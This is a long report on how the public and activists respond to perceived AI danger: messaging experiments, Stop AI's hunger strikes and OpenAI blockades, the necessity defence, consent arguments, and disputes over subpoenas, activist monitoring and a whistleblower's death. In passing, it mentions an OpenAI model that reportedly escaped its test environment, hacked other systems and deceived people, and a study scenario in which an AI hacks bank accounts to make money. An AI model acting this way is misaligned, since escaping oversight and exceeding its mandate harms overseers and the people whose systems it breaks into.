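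Warnings about jobs have been less effective in randomised experiments. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy*, ran nationally representative experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in America. Some participants read that AI replaces jobs and others that it creates them. Those who read that it replaces jobs were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments, and their trust in democracy suffered more. The experiments compared bad news with good news, so the difference may have arisen because the good news encouraged people. Either way, warnings about job losses do not seem a reliable way to get people into politics.

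The focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues suggest a reason. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* reports that Granulo has suggested telling people that AI's future "is not predetermined" and that democratic choices can shape it. That message would be meant to increase efficacy, but Granulo and colleagues' published experiments did not test it, since they varied only what people read about jobs.

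Making the danger seem closer doesn't seem to have much effect either. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read forecasts that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no forecast. Together, the three groups were more worried about unemployment than the control group, but no more likely to support a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. The earlier dates generally made no difference.

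According to ScienceBlog, people who read the 2060 forecast were more worried about job losses within the next decade than people who read the 2026 forecast, perhaps because they found a distant date more believable. If the same applies to warnings of extinction, a campaigner who says everyone may be dead in three years could worry people less than one who says thirty years, even if the three-year warning is right.

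The largest experiment that also looked at behaviour was about the economy rather than extinction. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). They randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by a fictional politician, or no statement. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. This statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from about 64%, and the share who mentioned job losses as a reason by 12.1 points.

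But the warning had no significant effect on whether people said they would sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by about three points each. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is therefore true of reassuring or mixed messages, but the experiment is not good evidence that warnings make people less willing to sign.

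Battiston and colleagues put real petitions on Change.org. Almost 43% of respondents said they would sign one, but only about 3% of the sample did. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so even this study can't show whether the warning changed what people did. When they surveyed 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared. The researchers were academics who declared no competing interests and received funding from the Italian province of Bolzano.

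None of the statements made people think they were more likely to lose their own job, so the experiment didn't test perceived personal threat. Battiston and colleagues describe a closer test by Anelli and others, in which workers watched videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Together the two studies suggest that a threat to people's own work may change their opinions about the technology specifically, while general talk of job losses produces a vaguer demand for action.

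Concern also rose without a matching change in policy views in four experiments that did not mention jobs. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports that describing an AI as autonomous made people see it as more harmful but no more in need of regulation.

Despite these weak results, online experiments can change political behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), researchers had frontier AI models talk to British adults about one of eight political causes, in two studies with 14,779 people. The conversations had sizeable effects on behaviour, including whether people signed a real petition with their own name and email address. A conversation can address a person's particular doubts, which may be why it works better than a politician's statement. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI conversations warning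 about extinction change what people do.

### What happens when a message names a culprit

Several AI chiefs have said that their products might kill everyone. In July 2026 the opinion research firm Engagious tested whether quoting them persuades people, using focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women who turned dials to show how they felt while they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives.

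In August Engagious replaced the three men with an account of an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it and many were horrified. Engagious thought the account made catastrophic risks much more believable. But the firm had also rewritten other parts of the script, had no control group and published no numbers, so this is only a promising idea about what persuades people. The firm was also looking for a message that would build support for regulation.

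Participants in its first round supported six specific safety policies whether or not they were worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, campaigners don't need to frighten people to get their support for rules such as compulsory incident reporting, although a ban on superintelligence might be different.

Both rounds used the executives and OpenAI as evidence that AI is dangerous. Researchers have mostly studied blame differently, by describing a harm and asking people who is responsible. In one scenario from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user asks an AI system to make money and it hacks bank accounts to do so. Participants blamed the system more than the user. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment based on real AI failures. People thought the AI had done more wrong when its failure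 violated a moral norm, but they did not judge the organisation or programmers behind it any more harshly.

Hou and colleagues also asked people to rank users, developers and AI systems by their responsibility for various harms. Reading about catastrophe didn't seem to make people blame developers more. But one of the harms was a chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours for a restaurant, and someone could believe that OpenAI is endangering humanity without blaming it for that mistake.

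These studies treat blame as an outcome. To learn whether blaming a company makes people more afraid or more militant, researchers would have to vary who is blamed while keeping the danger the same. No published experiment appears to have done this for AI, or compared a frightening message with an infuriating one, and measured both risk estimates and support for drastic action. Such experiments are feasible, since communication researchers have already tested messages that direct anger at soda companies for marketing sugary drinks to children.

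The basic version could use a fictional company, here called Norvane:

| Culprit | What participants read |
|---|---|
| A company | Norvane is building an AI system that could kill you and your family. |
| Its chief executive | The head of Norvane has decided to build an AI system that could kill you and your family. |
| Nobody in particular | The next generation of AI systems could kill you and your family. |

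A control group would read about something else. Blaming a company may make the danger seem larger, so either the blame or the higher risk estimate could increase support for a ban. To separate these effects, half of each group could read that independent experts put the risk at 1%, and the other half that they put it at 10%. If people supported a ban more when Norvane was to blame, even though they gave the same risk estimates, blame would be affecting support independently of perceived risk.

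Experiments should also vary how effective political action seems. Some participants could read that Congress is about to vote on a bill to stop the work, and others that it has just rejected one. *Political anger fuels support for violence mainly when voters feel ignored* (Dolan, 2026) describes research which found that intense anger went with support for undemocratic practices only among people who felt that politicians didn't listen to them. Researchers could vary the emotion itself by borrowing the method from the survey after 11 September 2001 and having people write about what makes them angry, or afraid, about AI.

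Afterwards, participants would estimate the chance of extinction by 2050 and of their own death in it, and rate how endangered, afraid and angry they felt. They would then answer separate questions about a legal ban, about activists blocking Norvane's doors and about one specific act of violence. *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions* (2026) supports asking about these separately, because it found that among 1,375 people on Extinction Rebellion's British mailing list, those who had experienced repression were more inclined towards rule-breaking protest, partly because they were less afraid. Researchers would also offer participants a real petition to see whether they act, and survey them again some months later to see whether any effects last.

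An experiment needs about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. Testing the three messages against a control group would therefore require about 6,400 people, fewer than in the Zurich experiments. Effects on support for violence are harder to detect because so few people support it. Researchers would need about 5,300 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 4%.

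The main argument for using a fictional company, Norvane, is that it would be hard to justify telling thousands of strangers that a real executive is about to kill their children and then asking whether violence is acceptable, especially after the attack on Altman's home. But people who know that Norvane doesn't exist may not feel threatened by it. Researchers could conceal this until the end of the survey. *AI Dislocation and Economic Ideology* (2025) describes a similar deception, in which people took a quiz that supposedly predicted how AI would affect their own jobs and then received a good or bad forecast at random. An ethics committee might accept a false forecast about someone's job prospects but would probably be more reluctant to accept one about their family's death.

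## Protesters who say companies are endangering their lives

Very few people go on hunger strike or chain an AI company's doors shut, so an experiment with ten thousand participants would probably include none of them. We have to rely mostly on what they say about themselves to learn how they get from feeling endangered to acting. Their statements are good evidence of how they reason, but can't show how common that reasoning is, because reporters quote people who protest and not those who feel the same and stay at home. The statements are also weak evidence of what caused the protest, since protesters explain themselves partly to persuade others and, like anyone, may not fully know why they acted.

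### How they explain themselves

Wynd Kaufmyn taught at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years before she joined Stop AI. According to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, she told a press conference in November 2025 that she had learned from presentations that every human life was at stake. She said she and her co-defendants believed there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years", and asked her listeners what they would do if they believed that. She said the three had decided "with heavy hearts and fear" to do everything they could to stop it.

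Someone who believes AI endangers her life might write to a senator or try not to think about it, rather than protest. Kaufmyn also blamed technology executives. Speaking from jail in August 2026 for Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, she said they knew they were putting humanity at risk and "they're doing it anyway, because they don't care". Guido Reichstadter, Stop AI's co-founder, said everyone who understands the threat has a duty to act. He also thought that acting worked, and told KQED that the group's blockades had drawn attention around the world.

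Martijn van Zomeren and his colleagues found that collective action involves blame, a belief that protest works and a group to belong to. The protesters had all three. Several Stop AI members once shared a house in West Oakland. Many of the protesters were activists before they worried about AI. Reichstadter had fasted over the climate, Kaufmyn had been a labour organiser, and Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, who joined Reichstadter outside Anthropic, had met him at a protest against immigration policy. Fear of AI may therefore have given experienced activists a new cause more often than it turned other people into activists. Many American voters tell pollsters that they expect AI to drive humanity extinct, yet only about 20 Stop AI members came to the press conference when Kaufmyn's trial began.

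She also had reasons for protesting besides extinction. From jail she spoke about surveillance, lost jobs, suicides and Israel's use of AI in Gaza. She might well keep protesting against OpenAI even if someone proved that superintelligence was safe.

### The hunger strikes of September 2025

On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter, then 45, set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's building in San Francisco and began a fast on water, vitamins and electrolytes. He gave a lobby security guard a letter asking Dario Amodei for a meeting. The SF Standard reported three demands:

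- that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI
- that it use its resources to end the global AI race through international negotiations
- that Amodei explain why he believed he had the right to risk human lives

Reichstadter asked for an explanation, which Anthropic could easily have given but which would have made nobody safer. By asking, he treated the danger as something Amodei was doing to him and owed him an explanation for. He had left his two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign, and said he wanted to guarantee them a future.

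A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, and Denys Sheremet began fasting outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Trazzi wrote that the race put "our lives and well-being at risk", along with those of "our loved ones". He asked Google DeepMind to halt development if other companies did the same. The demand was clever because a company that cites its rivals as its reason for continuing should find it easy to promise to stop if they all do. Keeping the promise would be harder, since no company can easily check what its rivals, especially those in China, are training.

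Trazzi gave up within about a week, after he fainted and two doctors advised him to stop. Sheremet continued. On a video call, Reichstadter coached him on vitamins and told him the story of Sodom, which God agreed to spare if Abraham could find ten righteous people there. Reichstadter said, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic."

Reichstadter stopped after 30 days because his "body was beginning to shut down", according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Amodei had not replied. Google DeepMind told The Verge in a general statement that safety was among its top priorities.

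### Whether such protest helps

Even people who shared Reichstadter's fears questioned his choice of company. Anthropic had a reputation for taking safety more seriously than its rivals, and a more reckless company seemed the natural target. His defenders thought Anthropic's reputation made it a better target. Many of its employees worry about safety and would have to walk past him on their way to work, and Amodei would look inconsistent if he warned the public of catastrophe while ignoring a man on hunger strike outside his office. Amodei ignored him, at least in public, and there is no visible sign that the strike changed Anthropic's plans.

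In experiments on other protest movements, published in 2020, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme tactics, such as blocking traffic, made people identify less with the protesters and support their movement less. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. They found that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. If AI protests have similar effects, Stop AI could make itself less popular but increase support for the more moderate Pause AI.

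Neither study is very informative about hunger strikes, which harm only the person fasting and don't delay people on their way to work. Both are more relevant to Stop AI's other tactic.

### The blockades of OpenAI

Between October 2024 and February 2025, Stop AI's members repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. On Saturday 22 February 2025, when the offices were closed, Reichstadter locked a steel chain through the front door handles, and he, Kaufmyn and others sat down in front of the doors. According to the SF District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS*, police told the protesters that they were on private property but could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, so officers cited them and cut the chain.

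Prosecutors charged Reichstadter, Kaufmyn and Stop AI's other co-founder, Sam Kirchner, with trespassing and other misdemeanours. All three readily admitted blocking the doors and wanted a trial for the publicity. Stop AI said it would be the first time a jury considered the threat of extinction from AI. In November 2025 an investigator from the Public Defender's Office served Sam Altman with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre. The office described him as "a potential witness in a pending criminal case", according to Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event*. The court quashed the subpoena in December.

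By then Kirchner had missed a court date and disappeared. On 4 December, police had again arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI, for allegedly breaking a court order to stay away. Kaufmyn became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco.

In June 2026 a jury convicted Kaufmyn on four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at the scene of a riot. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters could "endanger public safety as a means to an end". Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said Judge Michael Begert later dismissed the charge of interfering with a business over First Amendment (free speech) issues, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

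The court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, starting on 14 August, though credit for time served would cut this to seven. It also imposed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge that order. Kaufmyn was widely described as the first person jailed for protesting against AI, although Reichstadter had already spent time in jail awaiting trial.

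Her sentence did not deter everyone. On 10 August, four days before it began, police removed 13 people from OpenAI's Washington office, ending a two-hour student occupation (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

### The necessity defence

As he chained the doors, Reichstadter said people had a "right of necessity" to take non-violent action against "an imminent threat to our lives". He was already using the language of a legal defence, so his words may not be a spontaneous account of how he felt.

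Necessity excuses someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm. The textbook case is a hiker in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin to avoid freezing to death. Courts word the test in different ways, but it usually has four elements:

1. The harm was imminent.
2. The defendant had no adequate lawful alternative.
3. The defendant could reasonably expect the act to prevent the harm.
4. The act did less harm than it was meant to prevent.

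In California, a defendant who argues necessity must prove that the defence more likely than not applies. She must also have sincerely believed that her act was necessary, and a reasonable person in her position would have to have believed it too. If she offers too little evidence, the judge can prevent the jury from considering the defence.

Before the trial, Kaufmyn said that Mishaan would argue necessity. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for her as an expert, so jurors evidently heard something about the danger. It is unclear how Begert ruled on the defence, since neither the District Attorney's announcement of the verdict nor Gazetteer SF's report of the sentence mentions it. The jury convicted Kaufmyn on every count, so either Begert did not let the jurors consider necessity or they considered it and rejected it.

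**Imminent harm.** The hiker would freeze that night, whereas Kaufmyn spoke of a risk over one to three years. Her best reply is that the last chance to prevent a disaster can come long before the disaster. If a bomb has a three-year fuse but can't be defused after tomorrow, it makes sense to treat today as an emergency. Reichstadter made a similar argument when he wrote that "we do not know which day will be the last" on which people could still stop the race. But if nobody knows which day is the last, there is little reason to think it was 22 February 2025, and a court that accepted his argument for that day would have to accept it for any other day too.

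The claim that the protesters had no lawful alternative is probably the weakest part of the case, because the police had offered them one a few feet away. They could also have lobbied politicians or organised a march. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) shows hundreds of people marching to the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in July 2026, and KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reports a nationwide protest that October calling on Congress to regulate AI. Stop AI could answer that lawful campaigning is too slow, but courts seldom accept this argument. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court refused the defence to people who had disrupted a tax office in Arizona over American policy in El Salvador, partly because they could always have petitioned Congress. State courts in California don't have to follow that ruling, but they may find its reasoning persuasive.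 After her conviction, Kaufmyn said Stop AI was turning its attention to City Hall because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies".

**An act likely to prevent the harm.** Chaining the front door of a closed office could not have stopped OpenAI from training a model, because the computers are in data centres elsewhere. Even if it had, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have carried on. The protesters hoped to alarm the public until governments stepped in. That could happen, but it depends on many other people's decisions, and judges generally want a more direct connection between the act and preventing the harm. Even a direct connection may not be enough. Wayne Hsiung, an animal-rights activist, took 70 ducks and chickens from two farms in Sonoma County, California, which presumably helped those birds. He argued necessity, but the court convicted him and sentenced him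 to 90 days in jail, Plant Based News reported.

**Proportion.** Here Kaufmyn's case is strong. Locking a door for a few hours is trivial compared with the death of everyone on Earth, although a chained exit can be dangerous if there is a fire and somebody is inside. Suppose that the blockade lowered the chance of extinction by just one in a billion. With about eight billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved would be:

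8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 8

But the same calculation would also justify far worse acts than a blockade, and nobody can tell whether a protest changes the risk by one in a billion or in which direction. When the feared harm is extinction, almost any act counts as proportionate, so whether it is justified has to depend mostly on the other elements.

Kaufmyn's evidence was mostly about how great the danger was. Russell could help her show that her fear was reasonable, and Altman might have done the same if he had testified. Neither could have shown that she had no lawful alternative or that a chain would help, so the defence could fail even if every juror thought AI was likely to kill them.

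Courts don't always stop protesters from arguing necessity. In 2019 a Washington State appeals court ruled that a trial judge should have let Ken Ward present a necessity defense to the jury. Ward had shut a valve on an oil pipeline, which at least stopped some oil from flowing.

### An insider who resigned

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. According to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026), he wrote that both companies put beating each other and their foreign competitors ahead of safety. He warned that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire "real power and resources", and said that some people working on the systems thought they could threaten human life by the end of the decade. Two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Neither company immediately responded to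 requests for comment.

Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" covers his own life as well as everyone else's, but it doesn't show how frightened he was for himself. He may have meant mainly that the companies were endangering humanity, which is a societal concern, and included himself as part of humanity.

Coxon's testimony is better evidence than Kaufmyn's about how carefully the companies behave, because he had watched them at work. He was not much better placed than other researchers to judge whether superintelligence would kill people, and they disagree about it. Sceptics often suspect that such warnings are advertising, but Coxon denied that his was a "marketing stunt". Someone who has just quit has less reason than a chief executive to promote the company, although former employees often keep shares.

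Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, seems to agree with Coxon that the danger is grave, but he has stayed at Anthropic. How people respond to a danger depends partly on their options. Coxon could give up a job and have the world's press report it, but Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, had no job at an AI company to give up.

### Imposing a risk without consent

Coxon's metaphor contains a moral complaint. People may gamble with their own money, but not with a neighbour's savings unless the neighbour agrees. David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs the campaign group Evitable, put it more violently outside Kaufmyn's trial, where Gazetteer SF quoted him as saying that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". The argument runs as follows:

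1. Nobody may expose other people to a grave risk of death without their consent.
2. By trying to build superintelligence, frontier AI companies expose everyone to such a risk.
3. Most people have not consented.
4. The companies are therefore wronging most people.

If the protesters are right, the companies are doing wrong even if superintelligence turns out well. Similarly, a man who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger wrongs her even if the chamber is empty and she never finds out.

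Making people afraid can wrong them even if they are never injured. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked why the law shouldn't allow people to injure others as long as they pay compensation. One of his answers was that everyone would then live in fear of injury, and people who were never injured would get no compensation for that fear. A parent who lies awake worrying about superintelligence has similarly lost something, even if it never harms her children. But this can't justify prohibiting everything that people fear, or a groundless panic would be enough to ban vaccines.

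The second premise depends on how large the risk is, and people who think superintelligence is impossible or easily controlled will reject it. Most philosophical objections are to the first premise, because societies permit many risks that the people exposed never individually agreed to, such as the danger of traffic to pedestrians or of planes to people under a flight path. If every such risk needed the agreement of all those people, nobody could drive to work. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson therefore proposed a weaker principle. People have a right not to be exposed to risk, but others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Traffic roughly meets this condition, since even people who don't drive get their food by lorry.

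The comparison with traffic helps the companies more if the risk from AI is low. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a road crash is about 1%. If superintelligence had a 1% chance of killing everyone, it would add about as much to one person's risk of death as the roads do. At Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, it would add at least ten times as much. People can also learn from road deaths and build safer roads, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction.

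The companies' defenders can also point to the benefits. A 70-year-old with incurable cancer might accept a 5% chance of catastrophe for a good chance of a cure, and if Stop AI got its way, she might die of a disease that AI could have cured. Many philosophers, though, think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. The benefits also don't remove the need for consent. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even when the operation would clearly do him good. But unlike a patient refusing surgery, anyone who refuses superintelligence also refuses it for other people, including the woman with cancer.

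The best reply to Reichstadter is that democracies settle such questions by voting, and Americans have arguably consented through their representatives by electing a Congress that could ban superintelligence and hasn't. This reply doesn't fully work yet. Congress has never voted to let companies take a serious chance with everyone's lives, and its failure to pass a law is weak evidence of consent when most adults say that AI is developing too fast. Most of the people at risk also live outside the United States and can't vote there. An explicit law passed after a proper debate would weaken Reichstadter's objection for Americans, but answering it for most other people would require an international treaty.

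Markus Holdo, a political scientist at Lund University, thinks citizens may have to do more than vote. In *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (2026), he used Kaufmyn's case to argue that people have a responsibility to disrupt. He overstated Thomas Hobbes's position when he wrote that even Hobbes, a defender of obedience, thought subjects must always be able to revoke their consent to the state. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes denied that subjects could do this while the sovereign could still protect them. But he did think that nobody could give up the right to defend their own life, which is close to what Reichstadter claimed as he locked OpenAI's doors.

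Holdo also quoted the physicist Max Tegmark, who called the trial farcical because a 69-year-old went to jail for a peaceful protest while executives who say their products might cause extinction did not. The law forbids trespassing but not building superintelligence, so his complaint is really about the legislature. Connor Leahy of ControlAI wants governments to make creating superintelligence a crime, as building a nuclear bomb is.

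The consent argument is also a problem for anyone who wants to stop the companies by obstructing them. If a few dozen people could shut down AI development by chaining doors, they too would be deciding for eight billion others, including the woman with cancer, without their consent.

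## Critics who say companies have targeted them

Guido Reichstadter and Wynd Kaufmyn were afraid of what the companies were building, but other critics fear the companies, which can sue them, watch them or end their careers. There is good evidence that companies have sent critics legal demands, monitored protests and made departing staff sign restrictive contracts. Some people suspect that an AI company has physically harmed a critic, but no public evidence supports this.

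### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a more conventional company, and OpenAI was countersuing. As part of that case, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, NBC News reported in October. One was Encode, which had worked on California's AI transparency bill, SB 53. Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* that Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received two subpoenas in early August, one addressed to Encode and the other to him personally.

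Calvin told his story after the governor signed SB 53. thezvi's *OpenAI #15* quotes his account, in which a sheriff's deputy knocked on a Tuesday as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. OpenAI wanted all his private communications about the bill. Calvin accused the company of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, received a nearly identical demand. According to The Decoder, OpenAI asked for all the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. Johnston said that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have replied "man I wish".

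Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He said it was not suing Encode or Calvin, that using a sheriff to deliver subpoenas was standard procedure, and that OpenAI had only commented on how to make SB 53 consistent with other standards and had not opposed it.

Everyone agrees that OpenAI sent the subpoenas, but people disagree about why. It had a legitimate reason to ask about money from Musk, because Encode had filed a brief supporting his attempt to block the restructuring. But a request for any payments or messages from Musk and his staff would have covered most of that. OpenAI also asked for Calvin's private messages about a state transparency bill, which had much less to do with the case. The broad demands don't prove that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone, since lawyers in large commercial cases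 often ask for too much and expect to bargain. But whatever the motive, a demand that a company with a large legal department would treat as the start of a negotiation can alarm a nonprofit with a handful of staff.

In American federal courts, someone who receives such a subpoena can object in writing, and the party that issued it must then ask a judge to enforce it. Calvin refused to hand over his documents and said he heard nothing more from OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the affair "doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

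### Anthropic and the monitoring of activists

In August 2026, *The American Prospect*, a left-leaning magazine, reported that private intelligence firms were selling reports on opponents of AI and data centres (Boguslaw, 2026). RANE Network had offered the federal energy regulator an assessment of "anti-technology sector sentiment". Liferaft had scanned thousands of online posts for anger at AI executives and opposition to data centres. The article gave no evidence that a frontier AI company had bought any of these reports.

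The following month Boguslaw reported that Anthropic was building "an extensive monitoring system to keep tabs on activists". He relied mainly on a job advertisement and a podcast. The advertisement was for an intelligence specialist to track and investigate global threats, including terrorism, crime and activism. In the podcast, recorded in 2025, Anthropic's security managers talked about their work with Samdesk, a risk-detection company. Keon Ellison recalled that Samdesk gave them about an hour's warning that organisers had brought forward a protest near a visiting executive. Anthropic then took the executive into the hotel through a service entrance.

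*The American Prospect* also called Anthropic's approach "pre-crime", a term from a Philip K. Dick story in which police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. Common Dreams used the term in its headline, *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026). One of Anthropic's managers had instead described a goal of moving from reactive information-gathering to "predictive and preventative" work.

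Boguslaw wrote that Anthropic did not respond to his request for comment. *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle* (Ulaş, 2026), a Turkish summary of the story, said that the company rejected the allegations but quoted no denial. The closest thing to an explanation is Anthropic's earlier statement to *The Wall Street Journal*, in July, that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to notice early when someone is becoming more dangerous. The company does face threats. In April 2026, according to The Currency, a man slipped into its lobby and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed".

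Boguslaw's evidence shows that Anthropic follows protests that might affect its staff and thinks its security team should watch activism, but not that the company keeps files on peaceful critics or interferes with them. The protest Ellison described went ahead, and the protesters lost only a chance to confront the executive. But the job advertisement listed activism alongside terrorism without distinguishing lawful protest from violence, so a campaigner who reads it has good reason to ask what Anthropic would record about her.

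Boguslaw's other main example involved a threat, not activism. In 2025 Anthropic reported to San Francisco police that a user had told its chatbot, Claude, he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights". Police did not arrest him, and he later told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking. Anthropic refused to give police the messages, citing its policy. This protected the man's privacy but made it harder for police to judge whether he was serious. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for the company, which could be liable if it kept quiet and someone was hurt. But he warned that as AI companies "become more hated", they will face pressure to report people whom police should leave alone.

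Some simple arithmetic supports Goldman's warning. Suppose that 100,000 people post furiously about AI executives and that ten of them will attempt violence. A screening system that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags just 1% of the others would produce about 1,009 names:

9 + 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,009

More than 99% of the people on the list would be harmless. A company could reasonably use such a list to decide where to post guards, but would do great harm if it sent all the names to the police.

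### Employees who speak out

Many of the people who know most about a company's safety practices have worked there, and the company has more power over them than over outside activists. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to their shares. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it released most former employees from the promise.

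Anthropic had used such terms too. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that some of its severance agreements had banned people from disparaging the company. He said that Anthropic was removing these terms, would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns, and regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them. But according to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one post called McCandlish's remark about unclear wording "a straightforward lie" and cited former employees who said that the gag clauses were explicit. The agreements could settle the dispute, but few are public.

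In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Some of them said they feared retaliation, and six withheld their names. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws, which mostly protect people who report crimes, were inadequate because much of what worried them was legal.

It can be hard to tell whether a company has retaliated. Leopold Aschenbrenner said OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 partly because he had sent the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his departure, and had accused him of leaking information. Both accounts could be partly right, because a company annoyed by an employee's memo may look harder for a reason to dismiss him.

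California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses part of the problem. It bars developers of frontier models from punishing employees who warn the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger. Such a danger is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The largest developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report these concerns internally.

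The protection covers only employees whose job involves managing serious safety risks, so an engineer who works on something else may not qualify. It also doesn't protect someone who goes straight to the public, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has punished him or Evan Hubinger, who publicly agreed with him. But a junior employee may doubt that the company would treat her as well as it treated such prominent people.

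### The death of Suchir Balaji

Suchir Balaji worked at OpenAI for nearly four years. In October 2024 he told *The New York Times* that the company had broken copyright law by training its models on other people's work. On 18 November lawyers for the newspaper, which was suing OpenAI, named him in a court filing as someone who might hold relevant documents. On 26 November police found Balaji, 26, dead in his San Francisco apartment.

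The city's medical examiner ruled that Balaji died by suicide from a gunshot wound. In February 2025 the examiner and the police said they had found no evidence that his death was anything else. The front door was bolted from the inside, nobody had forced their way in, and the gun was his own.

His parents do not accept this. They said he had been in good spirits after a holiday with friends and had left no note, and they believed there were signs of a struggle in the apartment. A pathologist they hired considered the bullet's path unusual for a suicide and noted a bruise on the back of his head. They also sued the city for records they said it was withholding. OpenAI said it was devastated by his death and had offered to help the police. Altman later said he believed it was suicide.

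The family's objections raise questions about details but don't explain how a killer could have left through a door bolted from the inside. People who die by suicide often seem cheerful beforehand and leave no note. No public evidence connects OpenAI with his death.

Suspicion has persisted. Musk, who was suing OpenAI, told his many followers that Balaji had been murdered. The timing also looked sinister to people who already distrusted the company. *How to Stay Healthy and Well*, an Effective Altruism Forum guide for critics of AI companies, says that Balaji died "by either suicide or 'suicide'". Its author, who co-founded More Light, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, claims that the leader of a frontier AI company once made a veiled threat by warning that other people might do unpredictable things out of love for the company. The author names neither the leader nor the company,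 so others can't check the claim.

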